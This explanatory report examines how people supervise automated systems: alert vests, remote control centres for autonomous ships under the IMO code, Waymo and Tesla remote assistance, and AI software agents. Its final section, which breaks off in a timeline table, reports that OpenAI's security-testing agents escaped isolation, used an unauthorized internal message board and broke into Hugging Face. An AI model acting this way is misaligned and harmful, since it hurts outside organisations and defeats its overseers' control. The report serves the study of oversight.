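These missed hazards are most dangerous if the operator depends on the alerts. Someone who expects the vest to vibrate for every hazard has little reason to search the screens, and when it doesn't vibrate, they cannot tell whether the road is clear or the sensor has failed. An alert about one vehicle can also draw the operator's attention away from another that the system has failed to flag.

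Smallman and St. John acknowledge that automatic detection raises problems of reliability and trust, but argue that it is worthwhile because people are so bad at detecting changes. The argument is reasonable when people miss 40 percent or more of the changes, since a detector that caught 80 percent would still do better. It is weaker if operators stop looking and so miss hazards they would otherwise have caught.

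Showing fewer alerts may help. *Eyes on the Mission* cites a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues, in which people identified the important parts of a military scene better when the software highlighted only the most relevant items than when it highlighted every person and vehicle. An alert should also make clear what is wrong, whereas at Nogales every fault triggered the same tone. Neither measure helps with a hazard the software has not detected.

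None of the experiments on the vest, the gaze-based cues or CHEX measured the effects of false or missing alerts. A trial could do so by including some false alerts and some hazards that the system does not flag. If people with the vest caught fewer of the unflagged hazards than people with only the screens, that would be a drawback of relying on the vest, even if they rated their own awareness higher.

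## Autonomous ships and their remote operations centres

Operators who watch ships from shore also depend on alerts, but they often have more time to act on them. Two ships on a collision course may still be 20 minutes from colliding when their sensors first detect the other ship. The harder task is to judge whether the ship's planned manoeuvre is lawful and safe. An autonomous ship has to follow the same international collision rules (COLREG) as other ships, so its operator needs to know how the software has interpreted them.

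Few ships are crewless or remotely operated so far, but the number of successful trials is growing, according to *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. A Japanese project uses four ships and two remote operations centres, the control rooms from which people supervise or steer ships remotely, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

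### How the ship avoids a collision

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) draws on 100 studies and divides an autonomous ship's software into navigation, guidance and control. The navigation software combines data from radar, cameras, laser scanners, sound detectors and weather instruments with satellite positioning and AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. It uses this data to list nearby objects and estimate each one's speed and heading.

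For each object, the software calculates how close it will come if neither vessel changes course, and when. If that is too close, the software has to classify the encounter. COLREG gives two engine-powered ships in sight of each other different duties in three situations:

- In a head-on encounter, both ships turn to starboard (right).
- In a crossing, the ship with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed.
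- In an overtaking, the ship coming up from behind keeps clear. "Behind" means more than 22.5 degrees aft of a line straight out from the other ship's side.

A small error in another vessel's measured bearing can reverse the autonomous ship's duty. If the vessel approaches from the starboard side, close to the line 22.5 degrees behind the beam, a difference of a few degrees determines whether the autonomous ship must give way or should hold its course. In fog, when ships cannot see each other, a separate rule applies and neither has the right to hold its course.

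The guidance software then compares possible manoeuvres, and the control software sends the chosen one to the rudder and engine. Choosing is difficult because COLREG uses terms such as "safe distance" without giving a figure. Zhang and colleagues describe a solution that uses fuzzy logic, which scores how far a statement is true on a scale from 0 to 1. The method combines distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". A programmer still has to define the limits of "slightly", so an experienced navigator may object to a manoeuvre that the software rates as fully compliant.

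### What the operator can do, and what distance takes away

In remote supervision, the software navigates and the operator decides only whether to take over, whereas in remote control the operator steers. When a problem arises, the software first tries to solve it within a set time. The operator can accept or override any solution it proposes, and has to make a plan if it finds none. The operator may also spot a hazard the software has missed, but in the worst case neither detects it.

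Operators ashore lose what mariners call ship sense, the awareness that comes from the ship's motion, its sounds and the view from the bridge. They also often make decisions without direct contact with nearby vessels, whereas crews on conventional ships can quickly agree on a manoeuvre by radio. Video only partly compensates, because of delays and poor image quality. In a simulator test that Zhang and colleagues describe, an operator first had only radar data, then radar and a camera with a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, but said that a full bridge view would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. The view can therefore change a decision, but we can't tell from one operator how often this happens.

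Supervising several ships makes the problem worse. Under one proposal, an operator would watch up to six ships in quiet open water, inspecting each for about ten minutes every hour. Each ship would then go unwatched for 50 minutes at a time, long enough to travel ten nautical miles at 12 knots. An encounter with another vessel could begin and end between two inspections, so the operator would depend on the software to raise an alert.

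Operators may also trust a faulty picture more than they realize. In simulations of cyber-attacks on ships, 82.5 percent of cadets and 66.6 percent of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the systems, yet many kept relying on the systems after they were compromised. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the training set-up, since instructors had configured the simulator and trainees rarely questioned it. Operators in a real control room might be more suspicious, but they would also be using equipment set up by someone else.

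### One crossing encounter, layer by layer

To show operators how a collision avoidance system works, *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023) divides the information into what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do. This division resembles the Army's SAT model, but puts the sensor data in a separate layer.

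Suppose an autonomous cargo ship is sailing north at 12 knots. At 14:00 its sensors detect a ferry to the north-east, sailing west at the same speed. If neither changes course, they will collide at 14:20. The designers have told the software to stay at least one nautical mile from other vessels. In this invented example, the operator might see the following:

| Layer | Information on the screen |
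|---|---|
| Perceived information | One vessel: a ferry, 5.7 miles away, 45 degrees to starboard, heading west at 12 knots. |
| Reasoning | Collision expected at 14:20. This is a crossing with the ferry to starboard, so this ship must give way. Turning 30 degrees to starboard at 14:05 would leave 1.1 miles between the ships. Slowing to 6 knots would leave 1.3 miles. The ferry's crew would notice a turn more easily. |
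| Decision | Give way and pass behind the ferry. |
| Planned action | Turn 30 degrees to starboard at 14:05. |

The figures treat the turn or the change of speed as immediate, which it would not be on a real cargo ship.

At 14:02 the operator notices a small fishing boat on the camera picture. It is stationary on the new course, two miles beyond the turning point, and the ship would reach it at 14:15. If the screen showed only the decision and the planned action, the operator could not tell whether the software had missed the boat or planned a second turn. The first row lists only the ferry, so the operator can tell that the software missed the boat. The second row gives the alternative of slowing down instead of turning. The ship would then clear the ferry by 1.3 miles and pass the fishing boat a mile away.

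The reasoning would be more useful if the software had misclassified the encounter. If it treated the ferry as an overtaking vessel, the screen would show that the cargo ship would hold its course because the ferry was expected to keep clear. An operator who saw only "maintain course" might assume that the software had found no danger.

The error with the fishing boat is harder to notice because the operator has to spot the boat's absence from a tidy list, much like the missing rain symbol in the Western Australia experiments. The operator also needs a second source of information. If the boat were too faint to see on camera, all four layers would agree, but they would all be missing the boat.

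### The experiment with 34 navigators

Plans for supervising ships from shore assume that operators can understand a ship's situation well enough from a distance, as van de Merwe and colleagues (2023) note in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the team designed displays to support that understanding. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information people need to avoid collisions, then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators.

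For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. It also used four levels of transparency, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

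| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness overall | Better | Worse |
| Comprehension (level 2) | Better | Offset by transparency |
| Workload | No increase | Higher |
| Time to understand the decision and plan | Longer when the display included the reasoning | Longer |

The comprehension result is the most useful for designers. Busy traffic normally makes it harder to work out why a system has chosen a manoeuvre, because more vessels could be the reason. When the display showed the reason, the navigators understood it despite the traffic. Unlike most experiments in van de Merwe's earlier review, this one used trained professionals, so it is better evidence about the people who would do this work.

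Part of the gain may come from navigators simply reading the cause off the screen, as in the Army's squad-member study. That is still useful, because an operator who has just taken over a watch needs to know the cause quickly. But the navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the results do not show whether they would have overridden a dangerous manoeuvre in time.

An extra ten seconds of reading would make little difference in the ferry example, where the operator has five minutes before the turn, but in a narrow channel it could use up much of the time available. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to take care when extending the approach to time-critical work. To reduce reading time, a display could show the planned course first and keep the reasoning one click away, but the operator would then need a reason to click.

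In a related study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), including van de Merwe, tested navigators' awareness with SAGAT and found more mixed results. The navigators preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, but the layers did not improve awareness equally at all three of Endsley's levels. They also observed a tendency toward passive decision-making, which is a serious concern for a display meant to support oversight. The two studies support showing navigators the system's reasoning, but they do not support the assumption that each added layer will make navigators better supervisors.

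### Which displays have been tested with operators

Zhang and colleagues describe many other ways to present information to operators, from panoramic cameras to displays that adapt to the operator's workload. The evidence for these methods varies widely, and some popular ideas have never been tested with operators.

| Method | What the operator would get | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Voice prompts | Spoken guidance about the situation | Simulator experiments with beginners, using SAGAT: awareness and decisions improved |
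| Alerts on the sea chart | Warnings specific to the situation, shown on the main chart | Simulations: operators responded better and were more confident |
| 360-degree cameras | A full view without changing camera angle | A survey: 11 of 32 participants wanted them |
| Camera and map together | A panoramic picture beside a map that combines sensor data | Design sketches for an autonomous ferry |
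| Quick recovery screen | Coloured alerts and a short list of possible actions for someone called in suddenly | A prototype that experts talked through |
| Risk colours | Five colours showing how close another ship will come and how soon | A design proposal |
| Predicted tracks | Other ships' likely paths, with an indication of confidence | Computer simulations of the prediction methods |
| Adaptive display | More or less detail according to the risk and the operator's state | A framework that Zhang and colleagues propose themselves |

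The best-tested methods direct attention or prompt the next step, but do not explain a collision-avoidance system's reasoning. The voice-prompt result may not apply to experienced navigators, since beginners have more to gain from being told what to look for.

In the survey, 17 of the 32 participants asked for better tracking of how close other ships would come, and five wanted one large display of all their vessels. These answers show what people miss, but not what would help them. A 360-degree camera would restore some of the view from the bridge, but not the ship's motion or sound. Augmented reality could add labels and radar data to the camera picture, though the rescue-robot displays showed that graphics can cover what the operator needs to see.

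Risk colours shown alone have the same weakness as the confidence labels in the previous experiments. An operator who sees a ferry marked in red knows to be careful, but the message "collision expected at 14:20" also gives the reason and the time available. A colour can still help an operator choose which of several ships to look at first. But in the ferry example, the fishing boat would have had no colour, because the software had not detected it.

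The adaptive display is the most ambitious proposal and the least proven. The software would estimate the operator's state from measures such as response delays, workload and past interventions, then choose what to explain and when. An operator who is slow because they are thinking hard could look much like one who is overloaded, and the software might then remove the reasoning from the screen just when the operator was trying to follow it.

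Zhang and colleagues find that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. They acknowledge that evidence from ships in service is scarce, and call for trials that measure how quickly operators take over and how often they make unsafe decisions. Such trials would be more informative than further surveys of which displays people prefer.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, interviewed nine engineers and users of small uncrewed boats and observed three jobs, including a search for harmful algae and an inspection of underwater pipes. They conclude that current systems are poorly suited to beginners in changing inland and offshore waters, where operators must make timely decisions under uncertainty. These boats are much smaller than cargo ships, but people already operate them outside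 the laboratory.

### What the IMO code asks of remote operations centres

IMO adopted its non-binding *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026, and the code took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. The code exempts warships.

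The code defines situational awareness in nearly the same three parts as Endsley. Under the code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and take responsibility for the ship. The navigation system should also maintain adequate situational awareness of its own, which in practice means monitoring and analysing its surroundings and predicting what will happen. The system should make that analysis accessible "as necessary", but the code does not require it to appear on the operator's screen.

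Several provisions deal directly with remote operation:

- One human master is responsible for the ship at any given time. The master can be ashore, but has to be on board if anyone else is.
- The centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators need qualifications at least equal to the international standard for seafarers, and additional training in remote work.
- Operators should know the state of the data link, which systems they can control, and where control currently lies. Two places should never have control at once.
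- The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, act immediately and be independent of that system.
- Each situation should produce only one alert if practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences. A workstation that handles several ships should organize its alerts by ship.

These provisions address some of what went wrong at Nogales, where transferring control stopped the drone's engine and every fault set off the same tone. Under the code, control should pass between stations without being lost, and the two stations should synchronize all necessary information.

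If the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, for example after losing its link, it should notify its operators and enter a "fallback state" that the designers have defined and tested in advance. It cannot notify them over a failed link, so they need to know beforehand what it will do, something the Nogales crew did not know.

The code leaves the hardest questions about displays open. It gives no figure for "ample time", and "sufficient information" could mean the planned course alone or all four layers from the ferry example. The code calls for transparent software that provides accurate, timely and unambiguous information, but a display could meet that description and still take too long to read. To check a display, a regulator would have to test operators' awareness and time their decisions, much as van de Merwe's team did with the navigators.

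The chapter on manning does not fix how many ships one person may supervise. A centre that operates several ships needs a watch plan approved by the authorities responsible for those ships, and adding a second ship may require a review of the original approval. This is more flexible than a fixed limit, since six ships in the open ocean may be easier to watch than two in a busy strait. However, the authorities must judge the operator's workload with little evidence from real control rooms.

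Saudi Arabia proposed that the code cover human-automation interaction, but IMO postponed the matter to an "experience-building phase" in which countries will report on how the code works in practice. In May, the working group ran out of time to design that phase, and IMO plans to return to it in December 2026. IMO aims to adopt a binding version of the code by July 2030 that would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee also noted the view that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

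## Robotaxis and their remote assistants

Someone helping a driverless taxi remotely usually has seconds to understand the situation and has not been watching the car beforehand, whereas an operator ashore may have several minutes to work out why a ship's software plans to turn. Most robotaxi companies restrict these workers to remote assistance, in which they give the car information or advice while it drives itself. Tesla also permits teleoperation, in which a person steers the car from a distance.

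Much of what the public knows about this work comes from US Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in February 2026. They replied by letter. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, sent *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The senator's staff drew on the letters for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), which sharply criticizes the industry.

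### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out on the driver's side. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the road had two through lanes in each direction with no barrier between them. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way in the left-hand lane. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

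1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

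Nobody was hurt. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles.

The Waymo car behaved correctly until it received the remote assistant's answer. After that, the car and the assistant had the same wrong information about the bus. No passenger was in the car to point out the stop arms.

### What the investigation has left open

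The NTSB has not said what the assistant saw. It could have been live video or a still image, from one camera or several. The stop arms may have been outside the frame, or one of the passing cars may have blocked the view. The bus's lights flash, so they could look off in a single frame. Or the picture may have been clear, and the assistant misread it or pressed the wrong button. These explanations call for different remedies, so it is too early to say whether Waymo needs to improve the picture, the training or the wording of the question.

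The preliminary report doesn't give the times of the question and the answer, the software's confidence that the bus was loading, or how it weighed the assistant's reply against its own sensors. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the question to the passing cars, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The attribution is plausible, since traffic flowing past a bus is some evidence that it isn't loading. The same traffic could also have misled the assistant.

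Bad weather, video delay and a foreign driving licence all seem unlikely explanations. The weather was good, and the bus was standing still with its arms out, so a picture half a second old would have shown much the same scene as a current one. Senator Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence, but its complaint about foreign licences concerns Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan.

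The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding. When the investigation began in January 2026, the NTSB expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The assistant did give a wrong answer, but after the Nogales crash the NTSB criticized the design of the controls as well as the pilot who misused them.

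It is also unclear how many of Waymo's other school-bus violations involved an assistant. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo finished updating the software to correct the problem in mid-November 2025 and issued a recall covering just over 3,000 cars in December. CBS News counted at least four more violations by late January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

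The defect behind the recall caused cars to slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. A car does the same when an assistant wrongly answers "No", so footage from a camera on the bus cannot show whether the software or the assistant made the error. Investigators need the record of the car's question and the assistant's answer. The cause matters because a software update that helps cars recognize buses would not prevent wrong answers, except by reducing how often cars send questions.

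Waymo says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disagrees. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he puts Waymo's violation rate at perhaps ten times that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and he wrote it before the NTSB published the remote assistant's answer.

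### What the question told the assistant

The prompt combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The phrase "active signals" is also vague, since indicators and hazard lights are signals too.

The prompt did not state what the software had detected, what it was unsure about or what the car would do next, so it covered none of the three levels of the Army's SAT model. The remote assistant may have had more information elsewhere on the screen. The table compares the words the NTSB quotes with an invented alternative.

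| What the assistant might need | The actual prompt | A fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Is this a school bus with active signals? | Are the red lights flashing, or is a stop arm out? |
| What the software detected | A possible school bus | A school bus, stopped, with a red light |
| What it is unsure about | Not stated | Whether the stop arm is out |
| What the car will do | Not stated | "Yes" or "can't tell": stay stopped. "No": drive past the bus. |

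The last row would probably help most. An assistant who thinks they are only labeling a picture may answer as soon as one answer seems more likely. An assistant who knows that "No" will send the car past a bus that may be loading children has a reason to look again. A wrong "Yes" delays the car briefly, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. Under the fuller prompt, uncertainty is therefore a reason to keep the car stopped, whereas an assistant choosing between "Yes" and "No" has to guess.

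It is less clear whether the assistant should see the software's assessment of the situation. Waymo explains in its letter that a car may request help as an extra precaution even when it could confidently proceed, so the assistant cannot tell from the request alone how certain the software is. But the assistant is there to give a second opinion, and seeing a machine's reasoning can make people more willing to agree with it, as in the Western Australian experiments. If the screen had shown that the software judged the signals to be probably off, the assistant might simply have confirmed it.

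One way to avoid this is to collect the assistant's answer first and show any disagreement afterwards. If the software has detected a red light and the assistant answers "No", the screen could highlight the light and prompt the assistant to confirm. This adds a few seconds only when the two disagree, and the car is already stationary. A trial with working assistants would be needed to find out whether it reduces errors, because people who see many such prompts may start confirming them without checking.

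Other companies say they give their assistants more information. According to Motional's letter, the car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, which the assistant can approve or replace with another path. May Mobility's assistants likewise approve or suggest driving choices. Zoox's assistants can see what the car's sensors detect, hear what its microphones pick up and see what the car is planning to do. A display like Zoox's would have shown the Austin assistant that the car was about to pass the bus.

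These are the companies' own descriptions, and none of the letters includes a test of whether assistants make better decisions with such displays. A proposed plan also raises the problem of passive approval that Kaber and Endsley described, because an assistant who has approved a hundred sensible lane changes may approve the next plan without much thought.

### Can the car reject bad advice?

Waymo responds to worries about its remote assistants by saying that they do not drive. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that assistants respond to requests from the car, which then decides whether to use their advice. They do not watch cars continuously, and the average exchange takes seconds. The car's software drives throughout and usually resolves the problem before an assistant replies.

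This arrangement spares people from sitting for hours waiting for a rare event, but answering each request is like resuming a task after an interruption. The assistant has not seen the bus pull over or the children waiting on the pavement, and after answering returns to the pool to wait for another car. An assistant who gave a wrong answer in Austin might not have been watching when the car drove past the stop arms.

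The car can act without an assistant when it has to avoid a collision. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

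Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this, because the car accepted a wrong answer and broke the law.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of advice. The software can compare a suggested path with its sensor data and reject one that runs through a parked van. It has much less to check against when the assistant says that a bus is not loading, because it requested help when it was uncertain about the bus. Zoox promises that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a car can detect only conflicts with its own perception of the scene, which may be incomplete.

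The software could still avoid treating the answer as final. Suppose that before asking, it puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 percent, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A one-in-six chance of passing a loading bus is far too high, so the car should stay where it is and ask again. If a second assistant also answers "No", the chance falls to about 0.4 percent. This assumes that the two assistants make mistakes independently, which they would not if both were looking at the same misleading picture. If the software had started at 50 percent, one "No" would have lowered the chance to 2 percent.

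These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software combines an assistant's answer with its own estimate. But the example shows that "the car can reject advice" could describe two different systems. One rejects a suggestion only if it would cause a collision, while the other also weighs a factual answer against the evidence and the harm a mistake would do. The Austin car evidently did not reject this answer, but without the software's own estimate, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it should have.

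Markey had asked the companies to describe any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin incident, declined to answer and called the information confidential.

### When the operator drives

Tesla's operators can take direct control of a car, which Tesla's letter describes as a last resort for moving it out of a compromising position. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. The system also checks the connection and the state of the car before it accepts commands.

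Three of Tesla's crash reports show what can go wrong. Alvarez (2026) covers the first two crashes, both in Austin, in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*. The third happened in Houston in May 2026 and became public in July through Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

| Date | What happened under remote control | Speed |
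|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The operator turned a stopped car left across the street, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | The operator drove a stopped car straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site. | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | The operator was getting a car out of a dead-end street, drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump. | 2 mph |

All three cars had stopped before the operator took over. The first two each had a safety monitor on board who had asked for help and could look out of the window, but both cars still crashed. In its accounts, Tesla doesn't say what the operators could see or whether the monitors tried to warn them.

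The crashes show the limits of a speed cap. Both Austin cars were going 8 or 9 mph, within the maximum that Tesla later gave the senator. The Houston car was going at walking pace, but driving slowly does not help if the operator cannot see the stump. People driving rescue robots had the same difficulty.

Waymo has a much more limited tool for a similar problem. A specially trained assistant can prompt a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move forward at 2 mph and fixed steering angles until it is out of the traffic lane. The design shows how little movement a company can allow and still clear a lane, but Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training, so this example is not evidence that the tool works well on a real road.

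The number of such crashes has since grown. In the analyst blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counts five Tesla crashes of this kind in the federal data and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. In two of the five, Tesla had not marked the driver as remote in the relevant field, so the operator's role appears only in the written account. Tesla had those accounts redacted until May 2026.

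This count is not enough to conclude that advice is safe and remote driving is not. Waymo and Zoox do not let people drive their cars remotely, so their reports are very unlikely to include crashes during remote driving. Their assistants' mistakes are also harder to find. The Austin incident caused no collision and was discovered because the bus had cameras that record passing vehicles. Where there are no such cameras, a wrong answer might be recorded only in the company's own logs. Tesla's five crashes cannot be converted into a rate because the company does not publish how often its operators take over without incident.

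The two arrangements fail differently. When a Tesla operator misjudges the surroundings, the car can hit whatever the operator has missed. When a Waymo assistant makes the same mistake, the software should still avoid obstacles, but the car may do something illegal or dangerous when its sensors detect no obstacle. For example, it may drive past a loading bus, where the road ahead may be clear until a child steps out.

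### How much delay matters

The companies gave the senator very different figures for the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst delay reported | Can the assistant drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not given | No |
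| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not given | No |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |

The only company whose operators drive the car is therefore one of the two that gave no figure, although delay matters most to them. Senator Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph covers 4.47 metres a second, so in 300 milliseconds it travels:

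4.47 × 0.3 ≈ 1.3 metres

At 2 mph the distance is 27 centimetres. At 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, it would be 4.7 metres, about the length of a car.

The operator's reaction time adds to the delay. Suppose the video takes 300 milliseconds to arrive, the operator needs a second to notice a barricade and press the brake, and the command takes 80 milliseconds to return. At 10 mph, the car travels 6.2 metres before it begins to brake, 1.7 because of the network and 4.5 because of the operator. A faster link would help, but the car will still hit the barricade if the operator notices it too late. A delay of this size is unlikely to explain the July 2025 crash by itself, because the car crossed to the other side of the street and climbed a kerb before it crashed.

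These delays matter less for assistants who only give advice, because a person takes several seconds to look at the picture and answer. Waymo's delay is 100 milliseconds, or two-thirds, longer from the Philippines than from its US centres. Markey's office cites this as evidence against Waymo's claim that physical distance is relatively unimportant, but acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

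The whole exchange can still be too slow. Suppose an assistant sees a bus with its lights off and takes three seconds to answer "No", but the bus driver puts the stop arm out during that time. The answer was correct for the picture the assistant saw, but it is now out of date. Waymo's software is meant to keep checking its surroundings while it waits, and would have to detect the arm without the assistant's help. An answer could also include the time of the picture it refers to, so that the car discards it if the scene has changed. May Mobility's system already blocks expired commands.

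### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or about 43 cars for each assistant. The assistants do not watch the cars, and some of their tasks are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, so this ratio is not directly comparable with the proposal that one person should watch up to six ships.

How busy the assistants are depends on how often the cars ask for help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. The staffing figures alone are consistent with a wide range of request rates. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, and 70 assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so the cars drive about 340 miles for each hour an assistant works. If a request takes 20 seconds and assistants are busy half the time, each handles 90 requests an hour, or about one for every 4 miles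 driven. If they are busy a twentieth of the time, the rate is about one request for every 38 miles.

Markey's office wants the figure because frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo considers the number immaterial, since the cars resolve most requests without an answer, and says that requests per mile have fallen. But the expected number of mistakes also depends on how many answers assistants give. If they get one answer in a thousand wrong, the busier of the two invented cases produces more than 1,000 wrong answers a week and the quieter one about 100. Most would be harmless. Without the true figures, outsiders can't tell whether the Austin answer was an isolated mistake or one of many.

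Motional gave a little more information than the others. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6 percent now. This shows that its cars have learned to get round such obstacles, but not how often they need help with other things.

An average also doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic during a major power cut in San Francisco. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute this to difficulty with the unlit traffic lights. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that nearly 1,600 cars stalled but gives no source. Neither account establishes how many of the cars were waiting for an assistant.

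A rough calculation shows why a queue could form in such an event. If 1,600 cars all requested help at once, and 70 assistants each took 20 seconds per answer, the last car would wait nearly eight minutes. If every car then reached another dark junction and requested help again every three minutes, Waymo would need about 180 assistants to keep up, and with only 70 the queue would keep growing. Meanwhile, the cars would block one another, which might lead to more requests.

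A long queue would also affect the quality of the answers. Waymo assesses its assistants on speed and accuracy, and removes them from live work after a mistake until they have retrained. These are reasonable ways to manage individuals, but an assistant with hundreds of cars waiting has a strong incentive to answer after a first glance. The fuller prompt in the school-bus example takes longer to read, so it might help less at the busiest times.

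One remedy is more staff. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day, but a power cut can happen at any time. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road does not help those already stuck, but it keeps new ones from joining the queue. A car that can treat an unlit junction as a four-way stop without asking an assistant would help more, because a larger power cut would not increase the demand for assistants.

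Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, although California sets training requirements. In 2025, Waymo had the inspection firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme against an industry guide to best practice. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and examined the training, the daily work and whether assistants were driving the cars. The question about the bus, at least as the NTSB quotes it, would not have met the new code for autonomous ships, under which alerts should make the consequences clear.

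## AI software agents that work for hours unattended

When a robotaxi requests help, the assistant has one scene to assess and can respond in seconds. Someone who leaves a software agent working all afternoon may return to hundreds of steps to review, with no scene to look at. These agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, a file store or a program that runs code. People use them to write software and gather information, and developers run thousands at a time to train and test new models.

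A drone's supervisor can look at a map and a camera picture, but a software agent's work is scattered over web pages, files and accounts, and the agent may open several pages in the time a person takes to read one. Much of the record is also text that the agent wrote. When the agent reports that it has finished a step, somebody has to check that claim against the page or file concerned, whereas a fuel gauge gets its reading from the tank.

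Supervisors may have several records of an agent's work. The action log lists the agent's commands and their results. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while deciding what to do next. The summary is the agent's report to the user.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not identify them as the attackers until 20 July. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists signs dating back to May, several of which involve an unauthorized message board the agents had improvised on an internal server.

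| Date | Information available | Who saw it and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team observed both. |
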